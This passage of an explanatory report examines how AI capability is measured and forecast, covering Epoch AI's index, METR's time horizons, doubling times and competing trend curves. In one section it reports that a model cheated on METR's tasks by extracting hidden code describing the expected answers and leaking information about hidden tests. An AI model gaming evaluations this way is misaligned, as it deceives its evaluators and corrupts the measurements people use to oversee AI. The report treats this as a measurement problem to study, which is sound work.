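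The choice also affects forecasts. GPT-5 scores 2.65, so three more years of progress at 0.55 units a year would lead to 4.3. A forecaster who used the exponential version and drew a straight line through the same final year of progress would get the equivalent of about 3.5, which is lower by a year and a half of progress at the original rate.

Combining benchmarks this way also assumes that a logistic curve fits all of them, with only difficulty and slope varying. There is no obvious reason why tests of programming, geography and common sense should all behave this way. The mix of tests has also changed, as more than half of the benchmarks in the Rosetta Stone data date from April 2024 or later, and many of them test mathematics, coding or long chains of reasoning. If newer tests favour the skills that reasoning models are best at, part of the measured acceleration may come from the change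 in tests. METR's time horizons also began to grow faster in 2024, but its tasks range from very short steps to long projects that require many steps in sequence. The two measures may therefore be distorted in the same way, which would make their agreement weaker evidence of acceleration.

The objection does not apply to some claims. Any scale that preserves the order of models will give the same date for when the best model first matched GPT-5. If one company takes six months to get from GPT-4's level to GPT-5's and another takes a year, the first company was faster on every such scale. But no scale is enough by itself to determine whether the industry progressed faster from GPT-4 to GPT-5 than from GPT-5 to a later model.

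### Judging an index by its predictions

The best reply is that an index doesn't need true intervals if it predicts other things well. Economists use price indices whose construction is partly arbitrary, and forecasters could treat the ECI the same way.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that its combined capability scale predicted METR's time horizons better than a typical benchmark did, and covered more models. The researchers fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60% of the models that had both, and checked it on the rest. The R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average, was 0.85. Only 18 individual benchmarks had enough data for the same test, and their median R² was 0.62. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, reached 0.75. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but on only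 about ten models, and SWE-bench Verified did worse than guessing the average.

This is a fairly easy test, though. Capabilities and time horizons both rose steadily, so a model's release date would also predict its horizon quite well. A harder test would be to predict which of several models released in the same month had the longest horizon. METR's tasks are also mostly software tasks, so success here is weak evidence that the index predicts how useful a model is in other work.

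More importantly, scales with different intervals can predict equally well. In the original version, a time horizon in minutes is e^(3.69*C* − 4.58). In the exponential version, the horizon is proportional to capability raised to the power 3.69, and the predictions are identical. The researchers also tried replacing the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and the R² was 0.87, against 0.86 for the logistic. On the straight line, going from 50% to 60% is as large a step in capability as going from 80% to 90%, whereas on the logistic curve the second step is twice as large. The long upward trend would probably look much the same with either curve, since it joins many benchmarks end to end, but the sizes of individual steps are less certain.

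The reply justifies using the index, but it does not show that equal gaps on the index are equal amounts of capability. It gives "faster" a meaning in other units. For example, a rise of 0.55 units a year corresponds to a time horizon that doubles about every four months. People must then decide how much capability a doubling represents. If capability were proportional to time horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (about five hours) to Opus 4.6 (about 12 hours) would be larger than all previous progress in AI, which few people would accept.

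### Errors from the underlying data

The index also depends on which benchmarks it includes. The researchers refitted their scale to 100 random selections of benchmarks, and the annual rise stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units in 95% of them. Since all the selections came from one pool, which leans towards mathematics and reasoning, this test cannot detect a bias shared by the whole pool. The scores of individual models depend more on the choice of benchmarks than the annual rise does. Claude models did better than their capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Adding coding tests would therefore tend to raise Anthropic's models relative to Google's. Even splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software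 engineering and cybersecurity, which are useful for forecasts about those fields.

Many results are also missing, as the 1,324 scores cover only about a fifth of the possible pairs of models and benchmarks. The researchers think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because these have few high scores. Epoch AI now includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, where scores are most informative. The estimates can still be quite uncertain. For example, Epoch AI gives o1-mini a 90% interval from 133 to 138, which equals about four months of progress at the recent rate.

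A model's existing score may also change when new data arrive, even if nobody has retested the model, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. For example, o3 at its high setting scored 144.3 in one edition of the index and 146.8 in the later edition in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. A forecasting question about the index therefore has to name the edition.

Developers can distort results by publishing only their best scores, or by training their models to do well on particular tests. Epoch AI tries to limit selective reporting by running some tests itself and by collecting results from independent leaderboards. But Rosetta Stone used the highest score when a model had several results under different test conditions, which favours models tested more often.

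They also compared recent benchmarks on which major developers had reported results with benchmarks on which none had. Models' estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the tests that developers reported, or two to three months of progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large or larger, with an average p-value of 0.22. The comparison involved only 19 benchmarks, so it could easily have missed a real effect of that size. The effect may also vary between developers. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models train for benchmarks more aggressively. If so, the index would understate how far those models are behind the best closed ones.

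## Measuring capability by the length of tasks AI can complete

METR's time horizon measures AI capability by the time skilled people need for a task. This unit is more familiar than the ECI's points, which have no meaning outside the index.

A two-hour horizon at 50% means that the AI has an even chance of completing tasks that take a person two hours. People often misread the two hours as the time the AI works alone. According to METR, AI agents, which are models connected to software that lets them use tools and take many steps, are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

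### From human working times to a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, built the first version of this measure from 170 automatically scored tasks in three collections. SWAA contains 66 single steps of a software developer's work, which take people between 1 and 30 seconds. HCAST contributed 97 software tasks lasting from a minute to 30 hours, and RE-Bench contributed seven eight-hour problems in machine-learning research engineering. One of the easiest tasks is picking out the shell script from four file names, which takes three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. In one of the eight-hour tasks, the agent has to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

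A long task has to be a single piece of work. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Debugging a complex system is harder to divide, because each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

To time the tasks, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They made over 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if three people complete a task in one, two and four hours, it counts as two hours long. For 21 tasks without timed attempts, the researchers estimated the length.

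Each agent then attempts each task about eight times (six in METR's later evaluations). Some tasks have partial scores, which the researchers convert to success or failure using a threshold based on human performance. They also reduce the weight of similar tasks, so that a family of 16 related tasks counts only as much as four unrelated ones. Finally, they fit this curve to each agent's results:

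> probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon and *β* is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is nearly the same as the one behind the ECI, with ln *h* as capability and ln *t* as difficulty. The main difference is that the difficulties come from human times rather than being estimated in the fit.

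The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, which equal (*h*/*t*)^*β*. Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of its runs on 15-minute tasks and 20% of its runs on four-hour tasks. Its odds fall from 4 to 1/4, a factor of 16, when the tasks become 16 times longer, so the slope *β* is 1. Odds of 4 at 15 minutes then mean that *h* is four times 15 minutes, or one hour. The curve also predicts 67% on half-hour tasks and 33% on two-hour tasks. If the agent succeeded in 75% of its runs on half-hour tasks, no curve of this shape would pass through all three results, and the regression would find the values of *h* and *β* that made the three results together most probable.

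The method works only if the time a task takes humans is a good guide to how difficult it is for AI. Kwa and colleagues found that human time explained about 83% of the variation in average success rates between tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), which reanalyses METR's data, also finds that the logarithm of human time tracks difficulty for AI well overall, but the relationship has a noticeable kink between 2 and 30 minutes. Horizons in that range, which the best models passed through in 2023 and 2024, may therefore be harder to compare with later ones.

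### Why the 80% horizon is much shorter

A success rate of 80% means odds of 4, so the 80% horizon is *h* divided by 4^(1/*β*). With a slope of 1, it is a quarter of the 50% horizon, or 15 minutes for the agent in the example. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.8 and 1.

The gap between 50% and 80% horizons can be wider. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's horizons on the original tasks as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, a factor of almost 11. The 50% horizon was a record, but the 80% horizon was about the same as for older models, so a forecaster using 80% horizons would have seen almost no advance.

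The gap may arise because longer tasks give an agent more chances to make a fatal mistake. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers whether success rates decay like a radioactive substance, with the same risk of failure in every minute of human working time. If so, an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would have an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, about a third as long. The measured gaps are larger, so a constant risk cannot fully explain them.

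Tasks of the same length also differ in how hard they are for AI. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Such an agent can reach an 80% success rate only on tasks so short that few are too hard for it. This variation flattens the fitted curve and widens the gap between the two horizons.

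Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised claims about AI progress, thinks that even an 80% success threshold is too low. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he argues that unreliability is the main problem with generative AI and that a graph of 50% success does not address it. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few faulty tasks could distort the result. If one task in 50 had a scoring error that made success impossible, even a perfect agent would score only 98%.

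With a slope of 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% would have a horizon of about ten minutes at 99%. METR has not been able to check this extrapolation from the curve. It expects horizons at high reliability to grow about as fast as those at lower reliability, because the trends at 50% and 80% are similar, but this is also untested. A 50% success rate is not obviously low compared with people's. Only 286 of the 558 human attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded, although some of the people who failed may have given up.

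### The new task suite and the March correction

Time Horizon 1.1, which METR introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks from HCAST. It removed 15 others and revised 53, mostly because a description was confusing, the scoring was wrong or agents could easily cheat. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, which narrowed the uncertainty for the best models. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate.

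METR also moved its tests from its own software to Inspect, a system that the UK AI Security Institute developed. When METR ran the original tasks on both, the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78 minutes, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. These differences are well within the margins of error, but they are as large as some gaps between successive models.

The new tasks tended to lower the horizons of old models and raise those of recent ones, so some of the apparent acceleration in growth since 2023 came from the choice of tasks. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in their distribution of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them.

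The March 2026 correction, which cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, concerned regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme values when fitting a curve. Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that the penalty's strength had little effect on the long-run trend. It can have a larger effect on the estimated horizon of an individual model that succeeds on most of the tasks. Suppose a model succeeds 80% of the time on one-hour tasks. With a slope of 1, its curve reaches 50% at four hours. If a stronger penalty flattens the slope to 0.9 without changing the one-hour success rate, the curve reaches 50% at 4 hours 40 minutes.

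METR has published three sets of figures, which forecasters should not mix. The table gives 50% horizons, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets where METR or press reports supply them.

| Model | Original suite | Version 1.1, before correction | Version 1.1, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 min (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 min (1.6–6.9) | about 4 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min (28–94) | 60 min (32–106) | – |
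| o3 | 94 min (48–165) | 121 min (74–201) | – |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 h (1.1–4.7) | 3.6 h (2.0–8.0) | about 3 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 h (1.8–21) | 5.3 h (2.8–12) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | about 12 h (5–66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | – | – | at least 16 h |

The corrected values for GPT-4, GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 are rounded figures that Lee reported in April 2026. The GPT-4 and GPT-5 values barely differ from the earlier ones, partly because of rounding and partly because the correction mainly affected the newest models.

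Many of these intervals overlap, but overlap is a poor test of whether two models differ in ability, because the errors are not independent. If METR happens to choose tasks that are hard for AI, every model's horizon falls. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident about the growth rate than about any one model's horizon, and for the same reason the order of two models is more certain than their separate intervals suggest. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* objects that the intervals overlap even for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 15 months apart and obviously differed in ability. This objection is stronger for the newest model at any time, since its horizon depends on a few long tasks that earlier models mostly failed.

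### How the tasks ran out

METR needs tasks that an agent fails in order to find the task length at which it fails half the time. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. Those tasks were long enough when the best horizon was an hour, but Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the expanded suite.

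The estimate then becomes unstable. Suppose the longest tasks in a suite are 31 eight-hour tasks, and the slope is 1. An agent that solves 21 of them has a horizon of about 17 hours. If it solves 24, its horizon is about 27 hours, and if it solves all 31, these tasks set no upper limit on its horizon. Three tasks with faulty scoring could therefore change the estimate by ten hours. David Rein of METR warned that the measurements were "extremely noisy". When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it also added a notice that values above 16 hours were unreliable.

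The human times for long tasks are also poorly measured. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in version 1.1 that take at least eight hours, and estimated the rest. Such estimates can be biased. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, they found that its annotators had underestimated how long contractors would need for the easiest problems. This made weak models look worse than they were and made growth look faster. If METR's estimates for long tasks are too high, they will make the strongest models look better than they are, which will also make growth look faster.

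The 80% horizon is further below the suite's upper limit. Mythos Preview's was 3 hours 6 minutes, and the suite has many tasks both shorter and longer than that. Marcus makes this point against the claim that Mythos had "broken" the chart. Forecasters have good reason to prefer 80% horizons until METR has enough long tasks to measure the 50% ones.

A different problem appeared in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. By cheating, METR means exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it submitted intermediate work containing code that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR calculated the horizon in three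 ways:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The highest value is more than 20 times the lowest. Leaving out the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the upper limit in the second row is nearly six years of full-time work. Each rule also has a bias. Counting a cheating run as a failure can make the horizon too short, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Prompts and the wording of instructions can also affect how often a model cheats, so the result depends partly on how METR phrases its tasks.

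METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not much better than other leading models at software and research tasks. This may have been a sensible judgement about risk, but a forecaster cannot use it to test whether the trend continued, because METR had already assumed that it probably did. OpenAI had the right to review the evaluation before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

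### Whether the tasks resemble real work

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's results show almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. His first reason is that the tasks are contrived. Kwa and colleagues had themselves listed many of the ways the tasks differ from real work. The tasks involve no other people or agents, resources are rarely limited, and a single mistake seldom has severe consequences. Automatic scoring also excludes work whose quality is a matter of judgement.

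METR tested whether these differences matter by rating the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 features of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the agent is working. Agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but their performance improved at a similar rate on more and less messy tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. This supports using the measure to track growth, even if the horizons overstate what agents can do in real work. However, even the messiest tasks were scored automatically, so the comparison doesn't cover work that only a person can judge. METR later found that agents did substantially worse when people assessed their work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it.

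Witkin also objects that the human times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. METR describes the people it hired as skilled professionals, and most of them had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. It accepts that they lacked the knowledge of a project that an employee builds up over months, and says that its times are therefore probably longer than an expert would need in their normal job. In the original paper, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on a small set of problems from METR's own software. The agents' success rates matched those predicted from the contractors' times and were lower than those predicted from the maintainers' times.

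If the same ratio applied to the whole suite, Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours would correspond to between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours of a maintainer's work. METR therefore suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. A constant ratio would not affect the growth rate, since it would shorten every model's horizon by the same percentage. But the ratio may well rise with the length of the task, because knowing a project probably saves a larger share of the time on a month's work than on an hour's. In that case, horizons measured in maintainers' time would have grown more slowly than METR's chart shows.

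The third common criticism is that the tasks are nearly all software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Marcus points out that a 16-hour horizon on such tasks does not mean that a model can watch a new two-hour film and discuss its plot sensibly. METR agrees that the tasks are a limited sample. It found similar exponential growth but very different horizons in other fields, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. This is a serious limitation for forecasts about the whole economy, but less so for forecasts about the automation of AI research, much of which is software work.

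The bias towards tasks that a computer can score affects both kinds of forecast. Developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. This works best when a program can check each answer, so developers can train models on problems very similar to METR's. It is harder to train a model to choose a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. Consistent with this, OpenAI found that its agents did worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original suite, even though their success rate on research tasks of two to four hours had doubled between March and October 2026.

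### The November 2026 update

METR added longer tasks and tests of judgement on 20 November 2026 in response to the shortage of long tasks and the lack of realism. Kinniment and colleagues tested public models on them. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially on tasks whose answers a program can check, according to Newsroom America, which summarises a report by *MIT Technology Review*. The longer tasks should make it easier to measure the best models, but they also make human times more expensive to collect. METR explains in an appendix how it timed people and estimated difficulty. The update also contains robustness checks and a modelling method labelled MCI, but Newsroom America does not describe either.

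The results were weaker on tasks that require judgement. Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's staff found none of the models' evaluation designs useful, but they rated the work of recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both findings can be true if the bar is a minimum standard and a useful design has to be much better than that.

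The comparison with the previous year suggests that models are also improving at this kind of work. But there are only two grades, "clearly below" and "borderline above". They come from people who may disagree or change their standards, and they can't be converted into hours. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models did poorly on open-ended tasks. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on tasks that are hard to check. Forecasters can still extrapolate the time horizon for well-defined software work, but they have no comparable series for research judgement.

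## Extrapolating a trend and stating its uncertainty

To extrapolate a trend, a forecaster has to choose a series of measurements, the models that count as frontier, a start date and a curve. When the trend is in time horizons, changing the start date alone can move the forecast by a year and a half.

### Doubling times and start dates

If a quantity grows exponentially from *h*₁ to *h*₂ over a period *T*, its doubling time *d* is:

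> *d* = *T* × ln 2 / ln(*h*₂ / *h*₁)

In January, METR (2026) noted that time horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months. A sixfold increase is 2.58 doublings, so the doubling time was about 3.5 months. Forecasters reverse this calculation to find the time needed to reach a target horizon *H*, which is *d* × log₂(*H* / *h*₂). With more than two models, they usually fit a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon and take the doubling time from its slope.

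Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 320 minutes before METR's March correction. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, 31 times as long, or almost exactly five doublings. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three doubling times, from fits that differ only in the date of the first model included.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Confidence interval | Horizon reaches 167 hours |
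|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 162–223 days (original suite) | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 107–161 days | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | – | February 2027 |

The long series averages out errors in individual models' measured horizons, but it begins with GPT-2, which had a horizon of about two seconds and has little in common with a current agent. The short series describes current methods better but is noisier. The best horizon doubled about 13 times between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5, but only about six of those doublings came after the start of 2024. If METR had measured Opus 4.5's horizon at twice its true value, someone comparing the first and last models would count one doubling too many out of 13 in the long series, or out of six in the short one.

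Rates for a single year are even less stable. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated that horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he put the doubling time for 2025 at roughly 3.5 months, or 107 days. Between the two estimates, METR had measured the models from the end of 2025 and changed its tasks.

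Changing the tasks had a large effect by itself. On the original suite, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days and Opus 4.5's horizon was 289 minutes. Extrapolating from these figures gives a one-work-month horizon in June 2027, four months later than on the new suite.

### Which series and which models

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) defines the frontier in four ways. The usual method keeps only models that beat every earlier model on release. The second keeps the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. The other two use the best score available on each day, either holding it flat until the next record or drawing a line between records. Drawing a line prevents a period with many small releases from looking like faster progress. Epoch AI reached the same broad conclusions with all four.

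Epoch AI's current trend line for its Capabilities Index is fitted to record-setting models, so it predicts the score of the next record, not the best score on a given day. No model set a record between 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, and 1 September, but the line rose by about three points. A forecast of the best score on a fixed date should therefore be slightly below the line.

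A series for one company can accelerate when the industry does not. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that in spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's own version of the index. When outsiders converted its score to Epoch AI's scale and compared it with models from all developers, it was on trend. Todd's first explanation is that Anthropic had been behind and caught up. Estimates for one company also depend on whether they include unreleased models. According to the website Globaia, METR's November 2026 estimate of Anthropic's progress was higher than Anthropic's published one mainly because METR included newer internal models.

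The required success rate can also change the conclusion. In the discussion of *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* (2026), one reader pointed out that 80% horizons barely rose for some time after GPT-4, then grew quickly, and returned to roughly their earlier growth rate after o3. The 50% horizons showed no such slowdown. The 80% series avoids the shortage of long tasks but is not necessarily more accurate. A participant in the discussion of *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* thought that estimates of 80% horizons currently depend heavily on the analyst's prior assumptions.

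### Three curves through the same data

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. In faster-than-exponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and one such curve, the hyperbolic, reaches infinity on a finite date. A logistic curve starts out almost exponential and then levels off at a ceiling. The table extends all three from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, with a first doubling time of about four months.

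| Months after Opus 4.5 | Levels off at 1,000 hours | Exponential | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14.9 hours | 15.1 hours | 15.5 hours |
| 12 | 41 hours | 43 hours | 56 hours |
| 24 | 256 hours | 341 hours | 2,200 hours |
| 36 | 733 hours | 2,700 hours | 20 million hours |

After six months, the highest curve is only 4% above the lowest. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, a factor of more than four, and the curves differ by less than that even after a year. Measuring a single model therefore could not show which curve was right. Measuring many models helps, but the forecaster must also estimate the starting level and the growth rate from the same data, and small changes in those estimates can hide the difference in shape.

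METR compared curves fitted to data on models released between early 2019 and March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve. It rejects the logistic because growth has shown no sign of slowing, and when all the data come from the early part of a logistic curve, tiny changes in them can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. This is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling from the data, but it is not evidence that growth has no ceiling.

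Choosing between curves therefore depends largely on ideas about how AI works. Todd reports a common argument that growth will be faster than exponential because an AI that can plan and correct its errors well enough for tasks that take weeks should also manage tasks that take months. A commenter on his article replied that a junior developer who can complete a multi-week feature is not automatically as good as a senior one at guiding a project for years. If the commenter is right, longer tasks require additional skills, and progress on them need not accelerate.

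### How Epoch AI tested for a change in 2024

Epoch AI first tested its index for a break in trend using 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, of which 17 had set records. It compared one straight line through the records with two lines that meet at a breakpoint. It tried 5,000 possible dates for the breakpoint and chose 8 April 2024, which gave the smallest errors. The frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it.

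Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI compared them using two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters. Both favoured the break. Under the stricter one, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), the data were about 5.7 times as probable with a break as without one, which is moderate evidence. Someone who had thought a single line four times as likely as a break would now give the break a probability of 59%. When Epoch AI resampled its data 2,000 times, the two lines had the better BIC in about 80% of cases. The 90% intervals were 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the acceleration and March 2023 to August 2024 for the breakpoint.

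*I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* applies a similar test to time horizons, repeatedly removing a random fifth of the models and re-estimating the breakpoint. Half of the estimated breakpoints fell between late February and early May 2024, although some were as early as the start of 2023. This was puzzling because OpenAI didn't release o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, until September 2024. Some readers suggested that developers had already begun to use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and that this had helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June.

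The method may also explain the early date. Two lines that have to meet cannot represent a sudden jump, so if the data contain one, the fitted trend bends upwards before the jump happens. In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI allowed for a jump by fitting one line to reasoning models and another to non-reasoning models. With data up to September 2026, Epoch AI finds that the reasoning frontier has risen by 14 points a year and the non-reasoning frontier rose by 6. On 12 September 2024, the two lines were nearly five points apart, which is about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

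The April report also compared eight curves, from a single straight line to a hyperbola. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the earlier models, predicted up to six months ahead, then added the next model and repeated this. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best overall on three measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's horizons and a combined mathematics score. But several accelerating curves did nearly as well, and Epoch AI concluded that it "cannot pin down a precise growth rate".

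On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, a setting that developers have not focused on in training. The acceleration may therefore be confined to the kinds of work that developers train models on with reinforcement learning, since the other three measures consist largely of mathematics and programming. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a break. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* adds that the choice of benchmarks depends partly on what current models can do, which might distort the index and METR's horizons in the same way.

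### Error within a fit and error in the choice of fit

METR calculates its intervals for doubling times by resampling tasks and runs, so they show how much the rate might change with a different set of tasks. Under the interval for the fit that starts in 2023, the horizon reaches one work-month between May 2027 and February 2028, a range of nine months. For the fit that starts in 2019, the range is ten months, from February to December 2028. The central dates of the three fits span almost 18 months.

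If we treat METR's intervals as 95% ranges of a normal distribution, the fit from 2023 gives about a 95% chance that the trend will reach 167 hours by the end of 2027, while the fit from 2019 gives less than 1%. Both calculations could be statistically correct, but neither would account for the uncertainty about which years to include.

Errors in the starting level matter much less. Lowering the estimate of Opus 4.5's horizon by 20% would delay the forecast date of a work-month horizon by one month at the fastest growth rate and two at the slowest. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) discusses the March correction along with many other reasonable ways to model the data.

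Epoch AI's interval for its index covers more sources of uncertainty than an interval for the slope alone. Epoch AI refits the line to 500 versions of the scores to allow for measurement error, then adds the scatter of individual models around the line. Its central forecast for 1 January 2027 is 170 points, with a 90% interval from 166 to 176.

But this interval assumes that the line continues. At the end of February 2025, the interval around the non-reasoning line ran from 130 to 140. Extended to June 2026, that line reaches about 144, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162. A forecaster who used the line to predict the whole frontier would have been 18 points too low, several times the width of the error bars on either side.

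One remedy is to give each plausible fit a probability and combine their forecasts. If the forecaster gives the fits from METR's three start dates equal weight, and treats the 2024 fit as near certain to reach the threshold in time, the chance of a work-month horizon by the end of 2027 is about 65%. The forecaster chooses these weights by judgement and should publish them. The mixture should also include curves that have not fitted best so far, such as one that levels off, because the past data could not have ruled them out.

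### What a trend over time hides

In a line fitted through release dates, time stands in for the causes of progress. Developers have been using more compute for training and for inference (the computation a model uses to answer), finding better algorithms and expanding reinforcement learning. These inputs grew together, so the line cannot show how much each contributed or what would happen if one stopped growing.

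In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, and extra training compute did not explain roughly 0.30 of that. If compute stopped growing and everything else continued, the doubling time of horizons would lengthen from about four months to seven and a half. The unexplained part could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 units, so that doubling time could be between four and a half months and almost two years. It could be longer still, since researchers also need compute to test new algorithms.

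A single model's gains may also come from an unusually large training run. Todd notes that Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests it was about five times larger. If Anthropic increased training compute unusually sharply, it brought forward gains that would otherwise have come later, and it cannot repeat such an increase every few months.

### Whether the fast rate was a one-off

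*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* argues that time horizons have grown fast since 2024 because developers expanded reinforcement learning from a very small base. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of the compute in a training run, a developer can use ten times as much of it while raising the total by only 9%. Once it takes half, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. From then on, the compute used for reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as total compute.

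Epoch AI's estimates suggest that this point was close in 2025. It put reinforcement learning at about 10% of pretraining compute for o3, released in April, and at between 10% and 100% for xAI's Grok 4, released in July. The article therefore predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, after which horizons would again double every seven months. Two years of doubling every three and a half months would still have made horizons about ten times longer than under the old trend, so models would stay roughly two years ahead of it. The philosopher Toby Ord similarly argues that inference spending cannot keep growing faster than budgets, though Greenblatt disputes that this spending drove most of the gains.

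Greenblatt had considered a version of the one-off explanation in 2025, when he thought METR's data were consistent with a single jump at o3's release followed by progress close to the historical rate. The next models did not fit this well. Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 were significantly above his expectations, and Opus 4.6 exceeded them again. Cotra published predictions for 2026 on 14 January and found a month later that those for software engineering already looked much too conservative.

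Epoch AI's index shows no slowdown up to June 2026. The frontier rose 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. METR's results, though limited, also suggest no slowdown. Extrapolating from Opus 4.5 gives a horizon for April 2026 of about 16 hours with the 88.6-day doubling time and about 9 hours with the 196.5-day one. METR's figure for Mythos Preview, which dates from that month, was at least 16 hours. Poleg's *Old/New* cites METR's fitted doubling time since 2023 as about 129 days, using data up to April, which is almost the same as in January.

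The evidence for a further acceleration is weaker. Todd had calculated that Mythos's 80% horizon should be around six hours if the model was as far ahead as Anthropic's index implied, and he called this a key result to watch. METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes. That was still about three times the one hour Todd gives for Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, so it doesn't suggest a slowdown either.

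The argument about reinforcement learning could still prove right, because it allowed for a slowdown as late as 2027, and METR's estimates of 50% horizons have been too uncertain since mid-2026 to reveal one. The trend may also continue at the same pace even if reinforcement learning contributes less, because AI assistance could make up for the loss by speeding up research, as METR estimates it has at Anthropic.

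## Whether abilities appear suddenly

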